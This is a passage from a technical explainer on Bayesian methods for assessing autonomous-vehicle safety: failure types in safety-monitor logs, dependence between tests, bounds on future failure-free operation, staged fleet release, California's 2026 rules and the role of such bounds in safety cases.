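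Road deaths are so rare that this kind of detection would come too late to protect people. If an update raised a car's fatality rate a hundredfold, from the engineering goal to the human rate, the fleet would still drive 92 million miles on average before the first death. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 23 weeks, and the company will probably have updated the software again by then.

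## A vehicle's safety monitor: missing failure details and dependent outcomes

A car's safety monitor is a separate program that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes. It either allows the manoeuvre or intervenes, for example by switching to a simpler system that brings the car to a safe stop. The monitor can make several decisions a second, so the record of its decisions grows much faster than a record of road deaths. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a manoeuvre it should have stopped (a missed danger).

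In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can lead an assessor to a far too favourable conclusion when the record gives the number of failures but not their types.

### Judging what the monitor should have done

Each decision by the monitor counts as one trial, however many camera images and radar readings went into it. A good log records the software version, the inputs, the decision and the driving conditions. The assessor picks one narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban junctions in daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second. In an invented example, the log contains 50,000 decisions made under those conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers.

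To count the monitor's failures, someone has to work out afterwards what the right decision was, using a rule fixed in advance. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre and nothing else interfered, the recording shows what happened next. If it intervened, the recording can't show what would have happened otherwise, so a car that braked and stopped safely may have avoided a collision or braked for nothing.

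The assessor therefore has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention from the data logged before it. Salako and Muhammad cite two examples. Terrosi and colleagues recorded simulated journeys and replayed them with the monitor switched on. Schwall and colleagues simulated what Waymo's cars would have done on public roads, including how other road users might have reacted.

The count of missed dangers is more reliable than the count of false alarms, because missed dangers usually show up in the recording itself, whereas every false alarm is judged from a simulation. The theorems assume that all these judgements are correct, a limitation Salako and Muhammad acknowledge.

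### Two unknown probabilities and four theorems

Let P be the unknown probability that a decision is a false alarm, and Q the unknown probability that it is a missed danger. The monitor's failure probability per decision is P + Q. If P = p and Q = q, a particular record of n decisions with k1 false alarms and k2 missed dangers has probability

p^k1 · q^k2 · (1 − p − q)^(n − k1 − k2)

If the log shows only that k failures occurred, the assessor has to use

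(p + q)^k · (1 − p − q)^(n − k)

which depends only on the sum of p and q.

As with the cars, the assessor has prior confidence θ in the engineering goal ε, and wants to know how confident to be, after the test, that the failure probability is at most b. The assessor also needs a floor, because no real monitor is perfect. This can be a floor on the total P + Q, or a separate floor on each of P and Q. There is one theorem for each combination:

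| | Failure types unknown | Failure types known |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on the total only | Theorem 1 | Theorem 3 |
| Floor on each type | Theorem 2 | Theorem 4 |

In all four theorems, the worst prior has the same two-point form as for the cars. One point is the good monitor least likely to produce this record, and the other is the bad monitor most likely to produce it. The theorems differ only in which monitors the assessor's statements allow.

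P and Q are probabilities per decision, so they depend on how often real danger arises. If it arises in one decision in 10,000, a monitor that never intervenes has a failure probability of only 0.0001, although it is useless. A bound on P + Q is therefore informative only if it is well below the frequency of danger. Salako and Muhammad say their analysis could be extended to measures that treat dangerous and safe situations separately.

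### One failure after a long clean record

In the example, θ is 0.9, ε is 1.09 × 10^−10, and neither P nor Q can be below 10^−15. These values are only illustrative and come from the earlier study of road deaths, not from a real monitor's requirements.

If there are no failures, there are no failure types to identify, and the probability of the record depends only on the total. All four theorems therefore give the same result as for cars.

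Suppose the monitor has made just enough correct decisions to support some bound b with 95% confidence, and then raises one false alarm. The table shows how many more correct decisions the theorems require to restore that confidence.

| Correct decisions before the false alarm | Bound b | Type unknown | Type known, floor on each type | Type known, floor on the total only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.09 × 10^−8 | 1.4 to 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | no number is enough |
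| 21 billion | 1.45 × 10^−10 | 62 to 66 billion | 330 billion | no number is enough |
| 900 billion | 1.10 × 10^−10 | 9 billion | 14 trillion | no number is enough |

Salako and Muhammad highlight the last row, where knowing the type raises the requirement by three orders of magnitude, from 9 billion decisions to 14 trillion. A fleet of 10,000 cars whose monitors each made ten decisions a second, day and night, would take about a day to make 9 billion decisions and more than four years to make 14 trillion. In the first row, knowing the type makes almost no difference as long as each type has a floor.

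In the last column, the worst prior puts its 90% on a monitor that occasionally misses a danger but never raises a false alarm. The floor on the total allows this because missed dangers alone can satisfy it. Under this prior, no monitor that meets the goal can raise a false alarm, so after a single false alarm the confidence drops to zero and stays there. Confidence in the cars dropped to zero in the same way when the lowest possible fatality rate was zero.

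With a floor on the probability of each failure type, a good monitor can raise a false alarm, but this may be extremely unlikely. In the last row, the worst prior's good monitor has a total failure probability of 1.09 × 10^−10, nearly all of it for missed dangers, and a false-alarm probability of 10^−15. The bad monitor just misses the bound, and nearly all of its failure probability is for false alarms. It is therefore about 110,000 times as likely to have raised the observed false alarm. If the failure type is unknown, the two monitors are almost equally likely to have failed once, so the failure reduces the odds that the monitor is good by less than 1%.

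Each later success multiplies the odds by e^(b − ε), and in the last row b − ε is only 8.3 × 10^−13. Making up for a factor of 110,000 therefore takes

ln(110,000) / (8.3 × 10^−13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^13

successes. The floor enters through a logarithm, so raising both floors a thousandfold only reduces 14 trillion to 5.7 trillion.

This makes the separate floors important, because recovery is slow with them and impossible without them. Salako and Muhammad suggest basing them on the errors that even the best comparable systems make, such as those the strongest pedestrian detectors made in tests. However, Strigini (2021) points out that a simple monitor may have no systematic missed dangers, although the reasoning behind such a claim may contain mistakes. An assessor who takes seriously the possibility that a monitor has none cannot also set a positive floor for missed dangers. A single missed danger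 would then show that the monitor is imperfect, and the assessor would have to state a new prior that reflects this.

### A safe rule when the types are missing

If the log lacks the failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split of the failures and reporting the lowest. Two failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each, so the assessor applies Theorem 4 three times. If both types have the same floor, the worst-case confidence is lowest when both failures are of the same type.

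The rule works because the probability of k failures of unknown type is the sum of the probabilities of every way to split them among the types. For any single prior, the confidence when the types are unknown is a weighted average of the confidences for each split, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If the assessor can set only a lower bound on the total, the rule gives zero confidence after any failure.

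Learning either answer about the types lowers the worst-case confidence. This is impossible with a single prior, because if a false alarm would lower the confidence, a missed danger has to raise it. It can happen with a set of priors because a different prior is the worst one for each answer. Under one prior, good monitors almost never raise false alarms, and under another, they almost never miss dangers.

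Theorems 1 and 2 therefore give the correct worst case for an assessor who knows only the number of failures. But that result is a poor basis for a safety decision if someone can later look up the type of failure in the log, because the confidence would collapse whatever they found. The rule prevents this, though its answer may be too pessimistic to use. If an assessor follows the rule, investigating the failures cannot lower the confidence, because the confidence for the actual split is never below the minimum.

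### Decisions a tenth of a second apart

All these calculations assume that one decision's outcome doesn't affect the probability of the next. Salako and Muhammad's sample log makes this doubtful. Between entries, the distance to the object ahead shrinks by about 0.7 metres at a closing speed of about 7.4 metres per second, so the decisions are roughly a tenth of a second apart. A monitor that misjudges a scene will probably still misjudge it a tenth of a second later. The fleet's 9 billion decisions in a day therefore cover fewer than 9 billion separate situations.

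Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include doubt about independence in the assessment itself. They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, a Markov chain with two states, success and failure. It has two unknowns: the failure probability x of any one test, and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. To keep the overall failure probability at x, the probability of a failure after a success has to be

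(1 − λ)·x / (1 − x)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. Suppose x is 0.0001. With independent tests, the system has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, so bursts are a tenth as frequent as independent failures would be, and the chance rises to 90%. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the system passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, and a clean record of any length is no stronger evidence than one passed test.

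### Why a clean record can lower confidence

The assessor doesn't have to decide whether the tests are independent, only to state a probability δ that they are positively dependent, meaning that λ is greater than x. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, combine this doubt with the usual partial prior. After n tests without a failure, the worst-case confidence in the bound b is approximately

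θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ − δ)·e^(−bn) + δ)

provided that δ is no greater than 1 − θ. The first term is a system that just meets the goal, and the second is one that just misses the bound and has independent tests. The last term is a system that also just misses the bound but whose tests all have the same outcome. It is almost certain to pass them all, so its weight never shrinks.

One example is a safety system that acts on demand, with a claimed bound of 0.0001 and 75% confidence in a goal of 0.00001. The table adds a 1% doubt about independence.

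| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | almost 100% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.3% |

At first, the clean record mainly lowers the probability of the bad system with independent tests, so confidence rises. By about 54,000 tests, that probability is close to zero. From then on, the record mainly lowers the probability of the good system. With a failure probability of 0.00001, the good system would probably have failed at least once in 300,000 tests, whereas the system with λ = 1 would not. After about 322,000 clean tests, the assessor is less confident than before testing began.

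The decline does not depend on the two-point prior. In their first paper, Salako and Zhao use three complete beta priors with the same mean, 0.0001, and a 5% doubt in each direction. They prove that the worst-case confidence tends to zero if the assessor allows any positive dependence and the prior is continuous. The speed of the decline varies widely with the prior. By their formula, a million clean tests leave a confidence of 0.8% with the prior Beta(2, 20,000), 17% with Beta(1, 10,000) and 91% with Beta(0.1, 1,000). Confidence falls least with the last prior because that prior puts most of its probability very close to zero. The same feature made the 10-hour gamma prior so misleading for the robot in the first example.

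A system that might have no faults at all escapes the decline. If the goal ε is zero, the good system also passes every test, and the confidence levels off at about

θ / (θ + δ)

In Salako and Zhao's example of a reactor protection system, the assessor is 70% confident that there are no faults. A 1% doubt about independence then limits the confidence to 98.6%, and a 5% doubt to 93.3%.

Confidence in negative dependence, where failures and successes tend to alternate, has almost no effect on these results, because a long run without failures is strong evidence against such alternation.

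### How much doubt an assessor can afford

Confidence in any goal cannot exceed the same fraction, θ/(θ + δ), however long the test lasts. With θ = 0.9, an assessor has to keep the doubt, δ, below 4.7% to reach 95% confidence and below 0.9% to reach 99%.

In an example from Salako and Zhao, a small increase in the doubt sharply raises the bound. After 100,000 failure-free tests with a goal of 0.00001, the 99% bound on the failure probability is 0.000047 if the tests are independent. The bound is still only 0.000062 at a doubt of 0.2%, but they report a bound of 0.1 at a doubt of 0.35%. (Their formula gives about 0.26 with θ = 0.7, the value that matches their other figures.) The bound jumps because a doubt above about 0.26% is by itself too large for 99% confidence in any small bound.

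Driverless cars are far from the mileage at which the decline begins, but the ceiling already matters for them. Assuming that Waymo's cars caused no deaths in their 271.3 million miles, the worst-case confidence with θ = 0.9 that they are no deadlier than human drivers is 99.4% if the miles are independent. It falls to 98.3% with a 1% doubt about independence and to 94.3% with a 5% doubt. With the 5% doubt, no further mileage could raise it above 94.7%.

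More testing can't reduce this doubt, so the assessor needs a different kind of evidence. Salako and Zhao list the suspicions it should rule out: that the test cases happen to be easy, that the generator never produces the inputs on which the software fails, and that the oracle records failures as successes.

In the model's worst case, a system with λ = 1 that has passed one test will never fail again. It does not satisfy the bound on x, but its passengers are safe if the dependence continues in real use, so the falling numbers do not necessarily mean that the vehicle is dangerous. The danger arises if the dependence comes from the tests, as it would with easy test cases or a faulty oracle, and ends when they do. Salako and Zhao suggest also studying the probability of future failure-free operation, which would distinguish these situations better than a bound on x.

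The Klotz model is also crude, because each outcome depends only on the previous one and the strength of the dependence never changes, whereas a car may drive for hours in easy conditions and then meet a storm. Salako and Muhammad extend the model to three outcomes, so that a false alarm and a missed danger can affect the next decision differently. In their example, with a goal of 0.0001 and a bound of 0.01, the confidence again rises and then falls towards zero whenever the assessor has any doubt about independence. The more confident the assessor is in the goal and in independence, the longer the results stay close to those for independent decisions.

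### When a few failures help

A record with some failures can eventually support more confidence than one with no failures. A mix of successes and failures rules out λ = 1, where every test has the same outcome. The bad system's weight then shrinks as successes accumulate, and confidence can approach certainty. Salako and Zhao show this for driverless cars with a bound of one fatal event in 100 million miles. The car still needs many more miles after each failure, and even more if two failures come in a row.

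This recovery requires the doubt δ to be small compared with θ. If the failures are isolated and δ is at least θ, the worst-case confidence is zero, however many successes follow. Under the worst prior, every system that meets the goal then has λ = 1, which the mixed record rules out. As with the false alarm, confidence disappears because the assessor's stated beliefs allow every good system to have a property that the record rules out.

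### Popov's comparison with a model of driving conditions

A log can also leave out the conditions a car drove in. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, compares two models of the same record. The "black-box" model uses one accident probability for all miles. The "white-box" model, like Popov's model for changed driving conditions, uses a separate accident probability for each of five conditions and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain.

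In Popov's invented example, five cars drive 100 miles each without an accident. The first driving condition is the most dangerous, with an expected accident probability of 0.0066 per mile, and the assessor initially expects it to make up 10% of driving. The test cars drive 127 of their 500 miles in it. The table gives the confidence that the overall accident probability is below each of two bounds.

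| Assessment | At most 0.002 per mile | At most 0.003 per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 41% | 82% |
| Black-box model with a complete prior | 56% | 91% |
| CBI, as published | 54% | 93% |
| CBI, corrected | 41% | 82% |
| White-box model | 36% | 76% |

The published CBI figures contain a mistake. They take the prior confidence in a bound of 0.002 or 0.003 but place that probability at 0.001, where the prior confidence is only 3%. The mistake is visible at the bound of 0.003, where CBI appears more optimistic than the complete prior. This is impossible for a worst case over a set that includes that prior. After correction, the good and bad systems are both placed at the bound, so the test results don't distinguish them and the confidence doesn't change. Popov's main conclusion holds, because the white-box model still gives less confidence than CBI.

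It also gives less confidence than before the test, although nothing went wrong. The test miles raised the expected share of the dangerous condition from 10% to 23%, which raised the expected accident probability from 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile. If the mix of conditions had stayed the same, the expected probability would have fallen to 0.0020.

Whether the pessimism is justified therefore depends on why the cars drove so many miles in the dangerous condition. If the test reflects how customers will use the cars, the assessor has learned that they will face harder conditions than expected. If engineers chose difficult roads on purpose, the mix of test miles is weak evidence about future use, and the accident-free miles should only raise confidence in the cars' safety. The assessor can't tell from the total mileage alone which case applies, which supports Popov's argument for recording the conditions.

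Popov concludes that assessors should probably avoid models with a single accident probability and be sceptical of CBI results based on them. Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and model it is given. No prior in the set can give a lower confidence than CBI does with the same data and likelihood, but a more detailed record or a different model can. In their view, CBI would have been conservative in Popov's example if it had included the driving conditions.

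Both are right, but the practical objection still stands after the reply. An assessor who sees "conservative" in the method's name may assume that it covers every doubt, when it covers only doubts about the prior. The guarantee doesn't account for missing failure types, dependence between tests or changing conditions unless someone adds them to the model.

Popov acknowledges that the white-box model also makes a questionable assumption, that the five accident probabilities are independent. Under this assumption, a million safe miles in light rain would teach the assessor nothing about heavy rain. At the other extreme, the black-box model in effect counts each mile as if the car had driven it in all five conditions. A fault in the car's perception software could cause accidents in several conditions but not all, so a realistic model would lie between the two. Popov leaves to future work the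 question of how experts could specify links between the probabilities.

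## Releasing a fleet in stages: bounds on future failure-free operation

A regulator deciding whether a fleet may run for another year mainly wants to know how likely the fleet is to complete that year without a failure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call estimating the failure probability "just a mathematical detail" of answering that question.

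A bound on the failure rate can be used to predict future failure-free operation, but it gives a poor prediction. After k miles without a failure, the classical 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/k per mile. A car that failed at that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing another k miles without a failure. A regulator who planned around the limit would therefore expect a failure in those miles, even if the car had no faults.

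### 90% confidence that there are no faults

In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) start from a single belief, the probability θ that the system has no fault that could cause the failures in question. They assume nothing about how often the system fails if it has such a fault.

The following derivation takes θ = 0.9. Suppose that a faulty system fails on each demand with probability q, and write u for (1 − q)^k, its chance of passing k demands. After k demands without a failure, the chance of passing another k is

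(0.9 + 0.1·u²) / (0.9 + 0.1·u) = (9 + u²) / (9 + u)

This equals 1 if u is 0, because a system that always fails would already have failed. It also equals 1 if u is 1, because a system that never fails is harmless. The lowest value is in between, where the derivative is zero:

u² + 18u − 9 = 0, so u = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487

At that point the expression equals 2u, or 97.4%. Spreading the 10% over several values of q cannot give a lower result, by Jensen's inequality, as in the proof for the robot's damage rate.

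The number k has dropped out, so the answer is the same after a hundred clean demands as after a million. The same calculation works for shorter and longer periods:

| Further demands | Worst failure probability for a faulty system | Chance of no failure is at least |
|---|---|---|
| k/10 | 0.99/k | 99.6% |
| k | 0.72/k | 97.4% |
| 10k | 0.25/k | 92.7% |
| no limit | close to 0 | 90% |

Under the flat prior that Littlewood and Strigini considered in 1993, the same record of k failure-free demands gives only even odds of passing another k. The improvement over this comes entirely from θ, the prior probability that the system is fault-free. The lower bound on the probability of passing another k demands is 82.8% when θ = 0.5 and zero when θ = 0.

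Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that regulators would accept a claim based on fault-freeness alone. A 90% chance that avionics software has no dangerous faults might satisfy the rule that catastrophic failures are not expected in the life of an aircraft type. But few people would board if the other 10% could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe on every flight. They therefore want evidence from testing or operation that the failure probability would be low even if the software had faults.

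### When the prior is a set of intervals

In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad find the lowest chance of m further successes after k successes and r failures, given an assessor's probabilities that the failure probability lies in each of any number of intervals. For example, the assessor might give a 90% probability that it is at most 0.00001 and a 10% probability that it is higher.

When r is zero, one value of the failure probability, y*, most reduces confidence in future failure-free operation. It is low enough for the system to have plausibly survived k demands and high enough to make a failure in the next m a real risk. The worst prior puts all of each interval's probability at the point closest to y*. That point is the upper end for intervals below y*, the lower end for intervals above it, and y* itself for the interval that contains it.

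The difficulty is that y* depends on the answer. If φ is the worst-case chance of m successes, then

φ = (1 − y*)^m · (m + k)/k

and φ also has to equal the prediction from the prior that y* determines. Only one pair of values satisfies both conditions, and mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point. A computer can start from a guess for φ, find y*, place the probabilities, recalculate φ and repeat until it stops changing. Salako and Muhammad report quick convergence in every case they checked. For m = k the formula gives φ = 2u, as in the derivation above.

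An assessor who can't defend a failure probability of exactly zero may hope that "almost zero" will do. The table applies the fixed-point conditions to both beliefs and gives the worst-case chance of repeating the record:

| Demands passed so far | 90% confident of no faults | 90% confident of at most 0.00001 per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 88.1% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 35.8% |

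For short periods the difference is small. Over 100,000 demands, however, a system that just meets the limit of 0.00001 has only a 37% chance of avoiding failure, and no amount of failure-free operation can raise the bound above that. The same kind of floor limited the robot's damage estimate.

A single failure has a much larger effect because it shows that the system has faults. If the assessor has made no claim about how a faulty system behaves, the remaining probability can lie arbitrarily close to certain failure. The worst-case chance of future success is then zero, no matter how many demands the system has passed. Salako and Muhammad show that to avoid this, an assessor needs at least three intervals in addition to any probability that the system has no faults.

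Even a prior specified on three intervals can require many test demands. Salako and Muhammad compare a uniform prior with a partial prior that assigns the same probabilities to only three intervals, divided at 0.000001 and 0.0001. To reach a 99% chance of passing 46 further demands, the uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without a failure, and the partial prior requires 46,861. If one of the demands fails, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320, assuming that repairing the fault made no difference. They cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that this assumption is more cautious than restarting the count after the repair.

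### Growing the fleet as the record grows

Bishop and colleagues use the fault-free version of the bound to plan the release of a fleet in stages, an approach they call "confidence bootstrapping". A small fleet starts driving while confidence is still limited. Its failure-free record then justifies more driving, which extends the record.

The regulator chooses a required confidence, such as 95%, that no failure will occur. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation over which the worst-case bound meets this requirement. The bound depends only on the ratio of future to past operation, so the horizon is a fixed multiple of past operation. The table gives the paper's figures for a 95% requirement.

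| Prior confidence in no faults | Horizon as a multiple of past operation | Horizon as a multiple of time elapsed, for a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 93% | 10 | 2.32 |
| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |

In the last row, a prediction a hundred times longer than the record requires 95% confidence before the record even starts.

The horizon is shorter in calendar time if the fleet is growing, because a larger fleet uses it up faster. If a factory adds the same number of vehicles every month, the total operation after time t is proportional to t². With a multiple M, the calendar horizon h satisfies (t + h)² = (M + 1)·t², which gives

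h = (√(M + 1) − 1) · t

The production rate cancels out only while it is constant. With M = 5, a fleet that has grown steadily for five years has a horizon of 7.2 years. If production then suddenly quadruples, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes three years to recover.

Their most detailed example is a vehicle for restricted sites, such as a heavy truck in a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months, after which the factory adds ten a month. At month 24, the horizon would be 120 months if the fleet stayed at five vehicles, but with the planned growth it is only about 10 months. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

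The example for cars on public roads assumes no substantial confidence that the cars are fault-free. It assumes 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, and requires 90% confidence that there will be no accidents. At first, a rate that low is practically the same as zero, so past accident-free driving supports three times as much future driving. One test car drives for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the third. If there are no accidents, these 13 car-months support another 39, which nine cars would complete in 4.3 months.

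They consider the approximation acceptable for the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres. Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in March 2026, a pace at which it covers that distance in about a day. On public roads, the current method is therefore adequate for a pilot but not for a commercial service.

Growing the fleet more slowly gives the developers more time to find faults by other means, and it means fewer cars are on the road if a dangerous fault appears. It doesn't make any individual mile safer, because in this model the first million miles carry the same risk whether ten cars drive them or a thousand.

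### Where the prior confidence would come from

These bounds all depend on the confidence θ, and developers have been badly overconfident before. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development and verification.

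Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence for fault-freeness. A developer could show that the same process had produced similar products without faults, or that its verification methods catch nearly all the faults that such products normally contain. Both arguments require certainty that some earlier product had no faults, which nobody can have. At best, long use without failures shows that the earlier product's failure probability was close to zero, so the assessor still has to work with an interval of probabilities near zero.

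As with software updates, a claim of no faults suits simple safety monitors rather than machine-learned drivers. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a monitor that brakes when its laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle. A high θ is plausible on a closed site where such a monitor could deal with every hazard. They don't claim the same for city traffic, where dangerous situations can be hard to recognise and a car that braked whenever it was unsure would be useless as a taxi.

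### Conditions the pilot never met

Suppose a car mishandles a situation that arises once in 10 million miles. There is a 90% chance that the situation never arises in a million-mile pilot. If it is as common after the pilot as during it, the worst-case bound already allows for the chance of missing it, because such a rare fault corresponds to a small value of q.

The bound does not cover conditions that become more common as the fleet expands. A single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where the full fleet will drive, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter. Adding cities as well as cars therefore weakens the evidence at each stage, and so does an update between stages unless it is certain to do no harm. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a model with a separate failure probability for each driving situation, which would at least show which situations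 have little data.

The fault-free version of the method also stops working after the first failure, when confidence drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable early on, because an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is a strong warning if the target is one serious accident in 100 million. But even a car that meets the target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. A successful fleet will therefore eventually have an accident that makes the method unusable.

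### The risk before there is a record

Before the fleet has an operating record, the confidence horizon is zero. With 92% confidence that the cars have no faults and a 95% requirement for failure-free operation, the method can't approve the first trip, because in the worst case there is an 8% chance that a car crashes immediately. The pilot needs some other justification, such as a closed track, a safety driver or a separate argument that even a faulty car would rarely crash.

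In the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that building confidence through test miles exposes other road users to undue risk. He rejected phased release of software updates for the same reason, along with arguments that a system is "probably perfect". In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he wrote, "Driver-out 'safety testing' is unsafe". He would prefer to build confidence step by step in the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

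The mathematics supports part of this objection. Bishop and colleagues' method can keep the risk of each later stage within a chosen limit, but the first stage depends on prior confidence alone. The method also lets the decision-maker choose the limit, and that could be the vendor, even though pedestrians bear part of the risk. But unlike expanding by intuition, it makes that risk explicit.

In a presentation to San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman (2023) also asked for a much stricter standard, saying that there should be no fatalities for several years and that outsiders should be able to audit the companies' own reports. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week and matched the human fatality rate would have about seven deaths in three years, so for a large fleet this standard goes far beyond parity with human drivers.

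### A worst value or a narrow range

Judging a fleet by the worst prediction in the set (conservatism) can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by the gap between the worst and best predictions (robustness).

A system has passed 10,000 demands, and a regulator requires a 95% chance that it will pass 10,000 more. If the priors are beta distributions worth one imaginary failure and anywhere from 1 to 100 imaginary successes, the predicted chance ranges from 50.0% to 50.2%. It hardly depends on the choice of prior, but it is far below the required 95%. If the only assumption is 90% confidence that the system has no faults, the predicted chance ranges from 97.4% to 100%. This range is more than ten times wider, but the system passes because even the lowest prediction is above 95%.

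A wide gap between the worst and best values is informative even when the worst value fails the test. With 90% confidence in a failure probability of at most 0.00001, the chance of completing another 100,000 demands without failure is between 36% and 100%. The regulator should refuse approval, but the system may be excellent, and better evidence about the prior could change the decision. Salako and Muhammad show that as an assessor divides a full prior into finer intervals, the worst value approaches the value calculated from the full prior. The developer of a system with a wide gap may therefore gain more from justifying another interval than from further testing.

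### Staged releases in 2025 and 2026

Waymo releases its software in stages and has published its release criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve of them, including cybersecurity, the predicted collision rate compared with a human benchmark, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. A safety board approves each release and sets the pace of the rollout and a maximum mileage for the fleet. It also decides how to distribute that mileage among cities, since a release that can handle rain may encounter much more of it in one city than in another.

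The mileage cap is the closest industry equivalent to a confidence horizon, because it limits how far the fleet can drive on the existing evidence. But Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets and no formula for the cap. They say that a fully quantitative sum of all the sources of risk is not currently achievable, so the company combines the twelve criteria qualitatively.

The fixed-point conditions give an example of a bound that could be published. As in the earlier calculations, we assume that Waymo's cars caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles and that the system does not change. With 90% confidence that the fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, the chance that the cars drive another 271.3 million miles without causing a death is at least 94.5%. With 50% confidence, that chance is at least 80%. At 4 million miles a week, the cars would cover that distance in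 about 68 weeks.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gives the minimum for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case. The DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

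The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it finds that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define this term, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide to them. The guide also lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit and more test miles, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation.

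Neither Waymo's published criteria nor these accounts of the California rules include a bound on the chance that the next stage will pass without a failure. For a large fleet, the minimum mileage could support only a weak bound. Suppose a car completes the required 50,000 driverless miles without a serious crash, and the DMV accepts 90% confidence that it has no faults. The chance of another 50,000 miles without such a crash is then at least 97.4%, but that covers only about two hours of driving for a fleet of Waymo's size.

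## What a safety case needs from these bounds

The safety case that California requires is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe as a taxi in Phoenix", and breaks that claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can check. A bound on a failure rate can support one of the narrower claims.

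### A published framework for self-driving cars

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020. Older methods link claims, arguments and evidence. Assurance 2.0 adds side claims, which justify a step in the argument, and defeaters, or reasons why a claim might be false. Whoever writes the safety case has to refute each defeater or openly accept the remaining doubt. Each step in the argument either makes a claim more specific, replaces it with a more useful one, splits it, supports it with a calculation or adds evidence.

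The top claim in the framework is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Chen and colleagues replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument into 15 stages of development and use, such as test planning and incident handling. Each stage needs claims about its people, machines, methods, materials and organisation, and a further claim about how someone checked each one, which makes at least 150 smaller cases.

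Chen and colleagues fill in parts of this structure for AV2.0, a driving system from the British company Wayve in which a single neural network does all the driving. Most of the evidence is documents about the process. For example, the evidence that suitable people planned the tests is their résumés and reports that check them against a list of qualifications. The example contains no bound on a failure rate, although Zhao and Aghazadeh Chakherlou, two of Chen's co-authors, helped develop conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The paper acknowledges that its qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and leaves numerical confidence to future work.

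A safety case could use a bound wherever a requirement sets a numerical limit. Suppose the car must cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A calculation step could then combine the test record with a partial prior to show at least a 95% probability that the car meets this requirement. Salako and Muhammad propose using CBI results this way, as numerical claims that support a larger argument alongside other evidence.

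### The claims around a bound

The calculation shows only that the conclusion follows from its inputs. The safety case needs side claims to cover the rest, and each has a plausible defeater:

| Side claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|
| The log contains every relevant failure | The operator counts only crashes in which something touched the car |
| The tested version is the one in service | The company updated the software after the test |
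| The tests match the planned use | The fleet will drive more at night |
| The miles are close to independent evidence | The test routes were all easy in the same way |
| The prior confidence is justified | The assessor chose it after seeing the test results |
| The bound covers the right kind of failure | It covers the monitor's errors, and the claim is about deaths |

Doubts about these claims add up. Suppose the calculation gives 95% confidence in the bound if all six claims are true, and the assessor is 98% sure of each. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so there is a 12% chance that at least one is false. The assessor's confidence in the bound is then at least 0.88 × 0.95, or about 84%.

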